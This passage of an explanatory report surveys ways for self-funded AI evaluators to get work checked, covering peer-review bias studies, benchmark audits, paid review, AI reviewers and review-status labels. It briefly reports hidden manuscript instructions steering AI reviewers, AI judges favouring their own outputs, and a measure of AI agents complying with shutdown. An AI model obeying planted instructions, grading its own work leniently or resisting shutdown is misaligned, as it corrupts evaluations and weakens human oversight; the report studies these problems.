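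Names also affected whether people agreed to review the paper. Among those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named no author and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures was small enough to be chance.

Reviewers who knew a paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it also judged it less harshly than reviewers who learned his name later. When reviewers selected themselves this way, the penalty for being unknown was no longer statistically significant compared with full anonymity, but Smith's advantage remained.

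The experiment also used only one paper in one field. Reviewers may have guessed at the authors' nationality or background from their names, so fame may not explain the whole gap. Hardly any evaluator has a Nobel prize, so the gap between the top and bottom rows exaggerates the disadvantage of a self-funded founder compared with, say, METR. The middle row is the better comparison for most founders. Inoua had a university address, which an independent founder wouldn't have.

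*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a larger experiment on 500 submissions to a computer science conference, with less extreme differences between their authors. Two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and institutions, and two couldn't. The experimenters used the second pair's scores to measure quality, then tested whether seeing the names changed the first pair's verdicts on papers of equal quality.

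When reviewers saw the authors' names, the odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for one from a top university, and 2.10 times as high for one from a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook). The statistical model implies that these reviewers had about a 14% chance of giving a positive review to an average paper with none of these advantages, and about a 25% chance if it had an author at a top company.

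Reviewers at this conference chose in advance which papers they wanted to read. Those who could see authors' names asked for 22% fewer papers, and their requests favoured top universities and companies. The experiment ended before the final decisions, so it can't show how many papers got in because of a name. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites a separate critique of the experiment's design and methods, which is another reason not to rely on the exact multipliers.

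### Experiments with weaker results

Other studies found much less status bias. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate a research abstract, and varied the university and country attached to it. Any real difference in the ratings was probably smaller than 0.3 points on a 16-point scale.

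Nielsen and colleagues accept that an online survey with nothing at stake may understate the bias. Their participants also had to read the abstract, whereas an ordinary reader can ignore it. Being ignored is probably a larger problem for a self-funded project than the bias.

Hiding the author's name doesn't reliably help outsiders. Information Matters' *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* reports that when a venue switched to anonymous review in 2018, the most-cited third of research groups got moderately lower ratings than before, but the least-cited third didn't get higher ones. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) reports on a field study at a psychology conference, where early-career applicants scored slightly worse when reviewers didn't know who they were. The largest effect in that study was disagreement between reviewers, whether or not they saw names.

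Tomkins and colleagues summarise an older experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank, which covered 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*. Authors outside academia actually did better when reviewers could see who they were. In economics, that group probably included many people at central banks and government agencies, who are hardly comparable to a founder working from home.

There is fairly strong evidence that fame helps a paper, but much weaker evidence that obscurity hurts one once somebody reads it properly. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, which covers 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences, found that conferences where reviewers could see authors' names had fewer articles by people new to that conference. The study was observational, so other differences between the conferences may explain part of the pattern.

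None of these studies tested readers of AI evaluations. A policy adviser choosing which safety report to cite has less time than a journal reviewer, and often less technical knowledge, so the adviser may rely more on names, though this is a guess.

### Machine-assisted papers and the gatekeepers' response

Language models have made it much easier to produce something that looks like research. In *What a Beijing Screenwriter and Several AIs Found While Studying AI Safety*, Chen describes working with several AI systems and posting 57 papers in about two and a half months, on subjects from physics to AI alignment. Chen has a degree in film and media and says their scientific knowledge stops at high-school level. Chen sometimes had seven or eight models discuss a question until their answers converged.

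The papers drew some views and downloads, but nobody got in touch to discuss them. Chen openly acknowledges this and lists academic exchange first among the project's needs. The silence is understandable, since reading all 57 papers at two hours each would take nearly three working weeks. Agreement among the models isn't a substitute for that reading, because models learn from much of the same text and often agree with the person prompting them.

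Work like this also affects other unknown authors, including careful ones. Suppose that 30% of reports by unknown authors are sound, and that a quick look passes 80% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones. A report that passes then has a 53% chance of being sound, which is worth an hour of a busy person's time. If many weak reports appear and the share of sound ones falls to 5%, a report that passes has only a 12% chance of being sound. If AI-polished prose also doubles the share of unsound reports that pass, the chance falls below 7%.

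Good writing and tidy charts used to be modest evidence of effort, but an unknown author can no longer rely on them. Given the odds that an unreviewed report is unsound, a reader can reasonably skip it. A founder whose report is sound still loses that reader, despite having done nothing differently.

The places where such work appears have responded by tightening their rules. On arXiv, the server where most AI papers first become public, first-time submitters used to need only an institutional email address. Since January 2026 they also need to have co-authored an earlier arXiv paper in the same field. Anyone else needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author. The endorser vouches that the person belongs in the field but doesn't review the paper, so acceptance isn't evidence that the results are right. The computer science section also rejects survey and position papers that haven't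 passed peer review elsewhere, which affects founders who grade companies' policies more than those who test models.

LessWrong, a forum that carries a lot of AI safety research, does not require an endorsement. Its moderators read a new member's first post before it appears, and generally reject text written by a language model. Members must label any model output they include. For a founder who writes their own reports, this is easier than getting an endorsement, because approval depends on the text and not on knowing anybody. The rules on model-written text could be hard on someone like Chen, who writes in Chinese and uses a model to translate.

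Both sets of rules save readers' time but will sometimes keep out a good evaluation. The arXiv rule is more worrying for self-funded projects because it requires a connection, which a person with no institution is least likely to have.

### Errors in well-known benchmarks

One objection is that institutions also make serious mistakes. Two of the best-known tests of AI ability, neither of them made by an amateur, had many faulty items.

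SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software developers screened the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

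The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI had picked out as suspicious. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still enough to outweigh a difference of a few points between two leading models.

FrontierMath also had many errors, even though professional mathematicians wrote its problems. In June 2026, about 19 months after the first release, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

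These benchmarks contained errors despite a respected name and a large budget. Readers who trusted them more than a careful founder's test were partly trusting the name, as were the reviewers who saw Smith's name. Conventional peer review would probably have missed most of the errors too, because reviewers read the paper about a benchmark and rarely work through hundreds of its items.

Outside checking contributed differently in the two cases. OpenAI, which audited SWE-bench Verified, was not an outsider to the benchmark. But the problems and tests were public, and many companies had run many models on them. OpenAI examined problems that strong models kept failing, since repeated failures suggest that the problem itself may be faulty. It also had an incentive to look, because tests that reject correct solutions make its models seem weaker than they are.

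FrontierMath's problems are mostly secret, which protects them from ending up in training data but also keeps out volunteers who might spot a mistake. Epoch issued the correction itself. OpenAI, whose own scores depended on the benchmark, had an audit contract with Epoch and so had at least some part in checking it, though the contract doesn't show who found which error. An entirely independent mathematician would have struggled to contribute.

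In both cases, the benchmark mattered enough for somebody to pay to recheck it, and the organisation responsible had the staff to publish a correction. A self-funded test may have no more faults than these two had at release, but if only its founder runs it, nobody will notice faults such as 20 items that every model fails.

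## Ways to get work checked without an institution

A founder without colleagues can still get other people to check their work for mistakes. The free options mostly rely on strangers volunteering, and the more dependable ones cost money or take months.

### Publishing the materials

The simplest step is to upload the code, prompts, grading rules and transcripts to a public site. Hosting usually costs nothing, and tidying the files might take a couple of days. The founder may get a bug report or a code change, like the one a physician contributed to the reliability panels. Probably more often, the founder hears nothing and can't tell whether anybody looked.

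The upload should include the exact model versions, the grader's verdict on every answer, and the prompts the founder dropped, so readers can check for selective reporting.

Some prompts are too dangerous to publish or would lose their value once they entered training data. The founder can instead publish a *cryptographic hash* of the file containing them, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. A reviewer who later receives the prompts in confidence can recompute the hash to confirm that they are the originals, though this doesn't test whether the prompts are any good.

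### Registering a plan

A founder can register a plan, publicly stating before there are any results which models and prompts the project will use, how it will grade the answers and which comparisons will count. Readers can then see whether the founder planned 20 comparisons and reported only the most striking. The Open Science Framework, a free site for researchers, stores and time-stamps such plans. Writing one takes a day or two.

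Registration works well for clinical trials partly because nobody can secretly finish a trial beforehand. An API test may take an afternoon, so a founder could run it first and register it afterwards. One way to prevent this is to register a test of whatever model OpenAI or Anthropic releases next. New models come out often, so the founder won't have to wait long.

Nobody reviews an ordinary registration, so its time stamp is no evidence that the plan is good. Peer Community In Registered Reports, a free service run by researchers, sends plans to reviewers before the work starts. This suits slow projects better than ones that need to test a new model quickly.

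### Forum comments

Comments on a forum like LessWrong are free and arrive within days, though a post may get none. Commenters are good at correcting facts they happen to know. *Unjournal evaluating 1+ research output per relevant ~EA-funded organization* is a forum post that listed research groups and their grants. A commenter said that one group had received about $3 million from a funder, not $1.5 million, and the author promised to update the list.

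Commenters seldom rerun code or regrade answers, though, and an unknown author may get no comments, as in Abby's one-sided thread on Manifund. Sending the draft to the people it criticises, with a narrow question, will probably get a better response than posting it and waiting for comments.

### Workshops, conferences and journals

Machine-learning workshops and conferences normally give each submitted paper a decision and written comments from a few volunteer reviewers. Workshops often decide within a month or two, while conferences and journals take longer. Submission is usually free, but an accepted author may have to pay several hundred dollars to attend. Many conferences hide authors' identities from reviewers, so reviewers at least aren't told that an author has no university affiliation.

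Peer reviewers' comments are more useful than their decision to accept or reject a paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2014 and 2021. Each time, two committees independently reviewed the same tenth or so of the submissions, and one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. A single acceptance or rejection therefore gives a founder little evidence of the work's quality. Reviewers also rarely have time to run the code.

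The Alignment Journal, a new journal, began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It lists papers under review on its homepage, where people can volunteer to review them. This could help a little-known author find an interested reviewer, though people who volunteer may already be on the author's side.

### How The Unjournal works

The Unjournal is a nonprofit that pays experts to publicly review research, mainly in economics and quantitative social science. It doesn't publish the papers, so authors can still submit them to a journal. It charges no fees and depends on grants, including some from LTFF, which is now closing.

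To submit work to The Unjournal, an author fills in a form with a link to a public copy. One team member writes a short case for reviewing it, and another rates its relevance to real decisions from 0 to 100. The whole team then votes on a five-point scale, and the managers make the final choice, according to a talk by The Unjournal's founder at the University of Exeter (Reinstein, 2026). The team also picks influential papers itself, asking junior or little-known authors for permission but not prominent ones.

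A manager then recruits about two experts. Each writes a report and rates the work on criteria such as methods and communication, using percentiles that compare it with serious recent research in the same area. For each rating, the expert also gives a range that they are 90% sure contains the right value. A narrow range, such as 66 to 78 for a rating of 72, shows that the expert is confident. The experts also identify the main claims and assess the evidence for each.

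The Unjournal pays reviewers $200 to $400, including a $100 bonus for promptness, and they may also win prizes. Its *For prospective evaluators* gives a target average of $450, temporarily cut to $350 in August 2025 for lack of funds. Reinstein's 2026 talk again put the average at about $450. Reviews take 9.6 hours on average, according to a survey reported in Reinstein's *Inside The Unjournal* (2025), so these averages come to roughly $36 to $47 an hour. Administration adds a good deal to the cost of handling one paper, which Jintcharadze's *Support Open Evaluations of Impactful Research for The Unjournal* put at $1,267, including two reviews and a manager's report.

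The Unjournal gives authors two weeks to respond before anything goes online, and reviewers can correct clear errors that the authors point out. According to its *For research authors*, the response then appears beside the reviews with its own permanent identifier. A founder can't suppress a bad review under this process, though early-career authors can ask for a delay of up to 14 months, according to The Unjournal's *Recap*.

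The Unjournal aims to complete the whole process in seven to ten weeks, but it hasn't published how long it actually takes. Authors responded to 19 of 57 evaluations. Among the 22 cases staff examined closely, about a third of the papers changed substantially. Reviewers read the work rather than replicate it, and authors don't have to share their data or code.

### Whether an AI evaluation could qualify

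The Unjournal's published criteria don't require an institutional affiliation. Its *"Applied and Policy" Track* covers work that wasn't written for academics. Reviews in this track don't compare the work with journals, as reviews of academic papers do, and The Unjournal labels them separately to protect the reputation of its other reviews. A survey of experts about safety practices at AI companies went through this track.

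AI safety as a subject is a bigger obstacle. Only two of the 57 evaluations in Reinstein's talk fell under AI and emerging technology. In April 2026, The Unjournal asked its team and advisers whether it should do more on AI. Its *Response Synthesis* (2026) reports broad reluctance to take on technical AI safety, although one of the nine respondents wanted quick reviews of system cards and technical reports. Several preferred research on AI's effects on jobs. A quantitative study of what companies disclose would therefore have a better chance than a benchmark of dangerous prompts. Either would also have to look influential, which is hard for an unknown founder's work.

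Choosing a paper can take longer than reviewing it. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) discusses an October 2025 post by the well-known philosopher Toby Ord on how efficiently AI companies can improve models through reinforcement learning. Six months later, the team was still asking whether to review it. Some members suggested publishing with a single reviewer, or paying an expert to spend one hour on the most important claim. A founder could also hire an expert for an hour without going through The Unjournal.

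### AI models as reviewers

An AI model will review a report in minutes for a few dollars. The Unjournal's *Written Evaluation guidelines* let human reviewers use AI for tasks such as checking statistics, but not for generating the overall evaluation or the ratings.

Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, tested how close a model comes to The Unjournal's experts. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the same papers and criteria in a single prompt and told it to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving any scores. Forty-five papers had both human and GPT-5 Pro ratings. For the overall rating, the April 2026 draft gives these figures:

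| Measure | Two human experts | GPT-5 Pro and the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the ranking of papers (Spearman correlation) | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Agreement on the ratings themselves (Pearson correlation) | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Average gap between ratings | 11.0 points | 10.3 points |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. The 0.52 slightly overstates the model's agreement, because averaging the experts removes some of their individual differences. Adjusting for that lowers it to 0.44, almost the same as the correlation between two human experts. GPT-5 Pro was therefore about as good at ranking as another expert, but the sample is too small to be precise, and the correlation between humans could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66.

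The humans did better on Pearson correlation. GPT-5 Pro gave an average score of 80.6, compared with 74.2 from the experts, and scored very good and very bad papers closer to the middle. It also rated the papers' openness about data and materials 17 points lower than the experts did, though the experts barely agreed with one another on that criterion. The model rated each paper only once, and its training data may have included some of the papers or discussions of them.

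Founders need the criticisms more than the scores, but the evidence on the criticisms is weaker. A follow-up compared problems listed by a newer model, GPT-5.2 Pro, with those the experts had raised. The same model also judged whether the two lists matched, and human validation is still under way, according to *Results*, the project's page on this comparison. Reinstein told his Exeter audience that about half of the model's criticisms weren't substantive and that humans still agreed with each other more than with the model. His reading is more cautious than the paper's, which emphasises rankings. *Results* also warns that a model's criticism may be valid even if it is unmatched, because the human list contained only what managers had considered most important.

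Kim and colleagues compared AI and human reviewers by having 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether it came with enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers could open the supplementary files and code, and evaluation projects have plenty of both. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important. About a quarter of the points they raised were ones that no human reviewer had made.

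The AI reviewers' typical failings were lacking knowledge of the conventions of small subfields, losing track of material spread over many files, and exaggerating minor issues. Two AI reviewers raised the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans, so agreement among three models is much weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

A founder should run an AI review before publishing and treat it as a list of possible faults to look into. They shouldn't quote its overall rating to readers, because the model tends to rate work too highly and the founder could have rerun it until the rating improved. Klotzbücher and colleagues also warn that hidden instructions in a manuscript can steer an AI reviewer. A safety report may contain such instructions innocently, as test prompts, so it's sensible to remove them from the copy the model reads.

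### When the reviewer is also the model tested

Asking Claude to check a report that compares Claude with its rivals creates a conflict of interest. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how models judge their own work. In one test, models judged whether programs written by various models met requirements that software could check, so the correct verdicts were known. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed requirement in its own programs as in those of an unrelated model. Yet 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall, so high accuracy can hide this bias.

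Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points on medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective. A majority vote among five models from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and that older tests couldn't distinguish this from favoritism. Pombal and colleagues avoid this problem in the programming test because software supplied the correct verdicts.

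Hiding the models' names from the judge removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Using a judge from another company should help more, although *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them.

These experiments concern models that grade answers, so the results apply directly if a founder has Claude regrade Claude's transcripts. The risk is less clear if Claude only looks for statistical errors in the report, because none of these studies measured that. The founder can pick a reviewer model from a company whose models aren't in the test. If the project covers every leading company, no strong model is left, and a person has to grade the disputed answers.

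### Paying reviewers and offering bounties

Outside AI, the Medical Evidence Project looks for flawed studies that affect medical guidelines, and it budgets for paid reviewers of its own reports. A false accusation would hurt both the accused researchers and the project's reputation. The project has a $900,000 grant from Coefficient Giving, so a reviewer's fee is a small part of its costs, but for a self-funded founder the same fee might pay for a month of testing.

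A reviewer hired by the founder has an incentive to be lenient. The founder can reduce it by paying the full fee whatever the verdict and promising in advance to publish the review unedited. It helps even more if someone else chooses the reviewer.

An error bounty pays people for the mistakes they find. ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern that checks published research, pays reviewers a fee plus a bonus that is larger for more serious errors. The Unjournal's *Independent evaluations* offers prizes of $500 or more for strong unsolicited reviews.

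A bounty with no fee for the checking itself is cheap but may attract nobody. If checking a report takes five hours and offers a 20% chance of a $200 reward, the expected pay is $8 an hour. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence that a report is sound. Bounties work better for small errors that a reader can find quickly, such as a wrong grade on a single answer. The founder also needs somebody else to settle disputed claims, since otherwise claimants would have to argue with the person who pays them.

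### Replication and working with a critic

In a replication, the founder gives another person the code and prompts, then compares that person's results with the originals. Model usage costs only about $160 per model for the test priced earlier, but the work takes a lot of the other person's time. Rerunning the same prompts catches lucky results and some coding errors, but catching badly designed prompts requires writing new ones.

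A critic has a motive to find faults that a volunteer may lack. In what psychologists call an *adversarial collaboration*, two people who disagree design a test together, write down beforehand what each expects, and publish the result with both interpretations. The founder gives up some control over the design and probably several months, but readers learn that someone who wanted to find a fault had every chance to do so. An unknown founder will find it hard to recruit a critic who cares enough to take part, though sometimes the company that did badly on the test is the best candidate.

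### One-person benchmarks that others took up

In November 2023, Greg Kamradt, an independent developer, hid a sentence about San Francisco in a long text made of unrelated essays and asked GPT-4 to find it. He varied the length of the text and the position of the sentence, then gave the same test to Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which often failed it.

Anthropic reran Kamradt's test and disputed what it showed, arguing that Claude 2.1 tended not to answer from a single sentence that looked out of place. Adding one line to the start of the model's reply raised its score from 27% to 98%. Kamradt's scores were accurate for his prompt, but they mostly reflected this tendency rather than an inability to find the sentence.

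The test spread anyway, and Google and Anthropic reported scores above 99% on versions of it when they launched Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 in early 2024. Later that year, researchers at Nvidia published RULER, a harder set of tests of the same ability. They found that nearly all the models that were almost perfect at finding one hidden sentence got much worse at other tasks as the text grew longer. Companies had been quoting the original test for months, but by then it could no longer separate good models from mediocre ones.

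Paul Gauthier's benchmark for Aider, his open-source programming tool, was better received. The benchmark has 225 exercises in six programming languages, and OpenAI and Google have quoted its scores when launching models. But the exercises come from a public teaching site, and their solutions are easy to find, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

Adoption is only weak evidence of quality. Companies readily quote tests that are easy to run and show their new models improving. Suppose half of all tests are sound, and companies adopt 30% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. An adopted test then has a 60% chance of being sound, up from 50%. SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath both had many faulty items, though they were far more widely used than either of these benchmarks.

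Adoption gives people a reason to look for faults in a test. Kamradt learned more from Anthropic's objection than he could have from a company that only quoted his numbers. Safety tests may get less of this scrutiny, because a company gains little by publishing a test on which its model behaves badly.

### Spending $2,000 on checking

The plan below is for the test costed earlier, with 1,000 prompts and ten models. It values skilled time at $40 an hour, within the range The Unjournal pays.

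| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Register the plan and publish the code and transcripts | $0 |
| An expert criticises the plan before the test (4 hours) | $160 |
| A second person grades 300 answers (15 hours) | $600 |
| AI models review the draft and code (five reviews at $4) | $20 |
| An outsider reruns 250 prompts on three models ($120 for model use, 10 hours of work) | $520 |
| An expert reviews the finished report | $350 |
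| Bounty of $25 for each wrongly graded answer, up to 14 | $350 |
| Total | $2,000 |

The $160 is spent on reviewing the plan before the test because a reviewer who finds a bad comparison then can prevent a wasted test, but after publication could only point out the flaw.

The second grader gets the largest share because an error in grading affects every score. This person should not see the models' names or the first verdicts. If the two sets of verdicts agree on 90% of the 300 answers, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. The founder can also calculate kappa. If agreement were lower on one model than on the others, that would be a good reason to regrade that model's answers before publishing anything.

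For the rerun, the outsider should draw the 250 prompts at random from all the prompts the founder wrote, including the dropped ones, and test the models behind the report's main claim.

If each answer takes three minutes to check and 5% of the grades are wrong, a bounty hunter would need about an hour to find an error and earn the $25 bounty. If only 2% are wrong, the pay drops to $10 an hour and most people would stop looking. The bounty is the first item to cut when money is short. A founder with only $760 should keep the criticism of the plan and the second grader.

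None of this settles whether the test measures something that matters, which is partly a matter of judgement. The final reviewer can at least challenge the founder's judgement, provided the founder hasn't picked someone who already agrees. To reduce that risk, the founder can ask one of the tested companies, or a known sceptic, to suggest three reviewers for free.

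## Labels that tell readers how far a result has been reviewed

A *review-status label*, or badge, is a line or symbol near a report's title that shows which checks took place. This helps because few readers open a reviewer's comments, and "reviewed" on its own can mean anything from a friend's quick look to a full rerun of the test.

### What a label has to state

*Decompensated Liver Cirrhosis Research Network (UK-CLIF)* (Crisp, Tavabie, Enever and colleagues, 2024), for example, has the label "[version 1; peer review: 3 approved]" after its title. The article appeared on NIHR Open Research, a platform that follows the publisher F1000's model, in which articles go online before reviewers assess them.

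The label has a definite meaning because the platform defines its terms. Reviewers choose "approved", "approved with reservations" or "not approved". "Approved" means that a reviewer considers the paper scientifically sound and suggests at most minor improvements. "Not approved" means that fundamental flaws undermine the conclusions. The reviewers' names, institutions and reports appear below the article, so readers can see what each reviewer looked at.

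The label also includes the version, so readers can tell whether the authors have changed the text since. The platform asks anyone who cites the article to copy the words in brackets, so the citation also shows the review status. The article went online on November 6, 2024, and its three reviews followed on December 5, 13 and 23. It therefore had no reviews for the first month, a stage that platforms of this type mark "awaiting peer review".

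A label on an AI evaluation needs all of this and the names of the models tested, because a company can replace a model while the report on it stays the same.

### Schemes in use

Open-science badges have a narrower meaning. The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit, maintains their specifications, and journals award them. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) describes how this worked at the journal *Psychological Science*. Once the journal had accepted an article, its authors could apply for an open data badge by showing the editors that all the data they could share digitally were in an open repository. The award did not require anyone to check whether the data supported the conclusions. The badge then appeared at the top of the article, which also had to link to the data.

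The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs many computer science conferences, covers more kinds of checking. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* recommends three badges for papers with "artifacts", meaning the code, data and other files behind a paper. One badge shows that the artifacts are available, another that reviewers have evaluated them, and the third that somebody has validated the results. A paper can earn any combination.

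sysartifacts' *Badges* gives the wording that some conferences use. Artifacts count as "functional" if they are documented, consistent, complete and possible to run. Results count as "reproduced" if another team obtained the main ones partly with the authors' own files. ACM also has a badge for "replicated" results, which another team obtained with artifacts it developed independently. For an AI evaluation, rerunning the founder's prompts would be a reproduction, and writing new prompts to test the same claim would be a replication.

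The "available" badge is much easier to get. At OOPSLA, a programming conference, authors receive it for putting their files in a permanent location, without any evaluation. According to secartifacts, a site for computer security conferences, the files don't have to be correct or documented to earn this badge. But authors must link to the exact version the committee evaluated, because files on a site like GitHub can change later. At POPL, another programming conference, the publisher adds the badges to the papers, so authors can't add the badges themselves.

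The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) lets software projects certify themselves. SafeAI, a program that scans the code of AI agents for risks, holds its "passing" badge. OpenSSF's page *SafeAI* lists the project's answers to each criterion, many with links to the evidence. For example, a project must acknowledge most of the bug reports it received in the past two to twelve months and respond to reports of security flaws within 14 days. The badge covers these working practices and is not evidence that SafeAI finds the risks it looks for.

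Authors on forums such as LessWrong often begin a post with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident they are and how much work they did. The note costs nothing and can be very informative, for instance if the author admits to spending only a weekend on the analysis. But it is the author's own opinion, and a careful author may sound less confident than a careless one.

| Scheme | What the label claims | Who awards it | Evidence | When it stops applying |
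|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1000-type status | Reviewers' verdict on the paper | Named reviewers | Published reviews | When a new version replaces the one reviewed |
| Open data badge | The data are in an open repository | Journal editors | Link to the data | If the data disappear, though the early rules didn't cover this |
| ACM badges | The files are available or work, or others obtained the results | Conference or journal | Link to the files | When the files differ from the version evaluated |
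| OpenSSF badge | The project follows listed practices | The project itself | Answers to each criterion | When the project no longer meets the criteria |
| Forum status note | The author's confidence and effort | The author | Usually none | When the author changes the note |

### Labels on AI evaluation projects

The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation labels each of the four evaluations on its website "Published", "Under Review" or "Draft". The labels show how far along each document is, but the site doesn't name any reviewers or explain what review involves. The evaluation labelled "Under Review" already includes results, including a score of 44% for whether AI agents comply with being shut down.

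Readers can't learn much from the label "published" either. The foundation's published evaluation of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gives the model's "jailbreak resistance" as 71% but reports vulnerabilities in 12 of 94 tested prompt patterns, or about 13%. The two figures may measure different things. A reviewer would have asked about this, and readers could have found the answer through a link to the review.

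The same site lists six papers under the heading "Peer-reviewed and working papers" without indicating which are which. All six are dated March 2026, the month the foundation applied for charitable status. Conventional peer review normally takes longer than a month, so most of them are probably working papers, unless the work is older than the foundation. A reader could easily assume from the heading that all six were peer reviewed, when perhaps none were.

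Failure First labels individual claims instead of whole reports, which is unusual and potentially useful. Its report on independence tags many statements (D), (N) or (P), apparently for descriptive, normative and predictive. The tags separate factual claims from judgements, but they don't show whether anyone has checked those claims. For example, the report's false statement that METR's evaluation contracts come from AI companies is tagged (D). The closest the report comes to a "not yet reviewed" label is a note that human researchers should review it before it informs policy.

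The Emerging Evaluations Project publishes its code and prompts and describes its work as "reproducible". In ACM's terms, publishing these only makes the artifacts "available". The results count as "reproduced" only when someone outside the project has obtained them again, and the project doesn't say on its home page whether anyone has.

A self-funded project called *proofbundle* is more precise about what outsiders have and haven't checked. Its single maintainer writes software for AI evaluation receipts that other people can verify offline. According to its funding proposal, three independent implementations have verified the project's public test files, but the project still needs money for an outside security audit. An organisation that arranges such audits declined for now because it focuses on widely used software. Even with an audit, a receipt could show only that a test record is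 authentic, and the test's prompts might still be unfair.

Some notices only tell readers that a page is unfinished. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, a website based on The Unjournal's data, warns that its pages are "under active development" and that readers should expect rough edges. Readers therefore have good reason to check for a newer number before quoting one, but they can't tell from the warning whether an outsider has checked the current number.

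### What silence tells a reader

Most reports carry no label. An economic theory that goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom suggests how to interpret this. If people can prove the quality of what they offer at no cost, others should treat their silence as a sign of low quality.

Suppose the quality of reports is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each founder knows their report's score and can prove it. If readers assume that a report with no disclosed score is an average 50, every founder with a score above 50 will reveal it. The remaining undisclosed scores then average 25, so founders with scores above 25 also gain by revealing them. This continues until only founders with the lowest scores have nothing to gain from disclosure. Sensible readers would therefore assume that any report without a label is of the lowest quality.

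The argument is weaker when a review costs money. Suppose the cost is equivalent to 30 points. Founders whose reports score above 60 will still pay for a review, while those below 60 will stay silent. A founder at exactly 60 is indifferent, because 60 minus the cost of 30 equals the average score of the silent reports. In this example, 60% of founders have no label, including many whose work is decent. Silence from a founder who can't afford a reviewer is therefore weaker evidence of poor work than silence from a company with a large budget.

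Real readers also don't draw the conclusions the theory predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information before the other acted. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, as predicted. But many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Those who stayed silent judged this fairly accurately, and they withheld more when they expected the others to be less suspicious.

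Readers of AI evaluations rarely get that kind of feedback. Someone who cites a faulty report may not find out for years, if ever. They may also not know that the report could have been reviewed, so they won't find it odd that it wasn't. VoxEU, an economics website, recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A founder can do this for their own readers by printing "not yet reviewed" on any report that hasn't been reviewed.

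### How much a label should change a reader's mind

The value of a label depends on how strict the review was, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 claims in reports by unknown authors are sound and 600 are not. A review passes 80% of the sound claims and 30% of the unsound ones:

P(sound | passed) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 64%

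The review passes 320 sound claims and 180 unsound ones, so a reader who sees the label can raise their confidence in a claim from 40% to 64%. More than a third of the labelled claims are still unsound. If a second reviewer is equally strict and makes different mistakes from the first, a claim that passes both reviews has an 83% chance of being sound.

If the reviewer is lenient and passes 70% of the unsound claims, the label covers 320 sound claims and 420 unsound ones, and confidence rises only to 43%. Even if this reviewer passed every sound claim, confidence would reach just 49%. A label is of little use unless the reviewer often rejects bad work, and readers can judge this only if they can see who the reviewer was and, preferably, some of their rejections.

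Failed reviews are informative too. With the stricter reviewer, 80 sound claims and 420 unsound ones fail, so a claim that fails has only a 16% chance of being sound. This gives authors a reason not to disclose a failed review.

Careful founders have a reason to print "not yet reviewed", because an honest label should make readers slightly more confident in a claim than no label would. Suppose that half of all claims go to the stricter reviewer and that authors mention only the passes. The unlabelled claims then include both those that nobody reviewed and those that failed. Out of 1,000 claims, 750 have no label, and 240 of those are sound. An unlabelled claim therefore has a 32% chance of being sound, compared with 40% for a claim that nobody has reviewed.

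A founder whose report failed review can still print the same label on it. It helps if reviewers publish their reviews themselves, or if the founder publicly names the reviewer before the review starts.

### Whether badges change what researchers do

*Psychological Science* began offering badges in January 2014. Kidwell and colleagues compared it with four psychology journals that didn't, using 2,478 articles published between 2012 and May 2015. The average share of *Psychological Science* articles reporting open data rose from 2.5% before the badges to 22.8% afterwards, reaching 39.4% in the first half of 2015. In the other journals, it fell from 3.3% to 2.1% over the same period.

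An article can report open data and then link to a file that is missing or useless, so people trained for the study also opened the files. The badge turned out to be a fairly good guide to what they would find:

| Articles that reported data at a website or repository | Number | Data were there | Data were complete |
|---|---|---|---|
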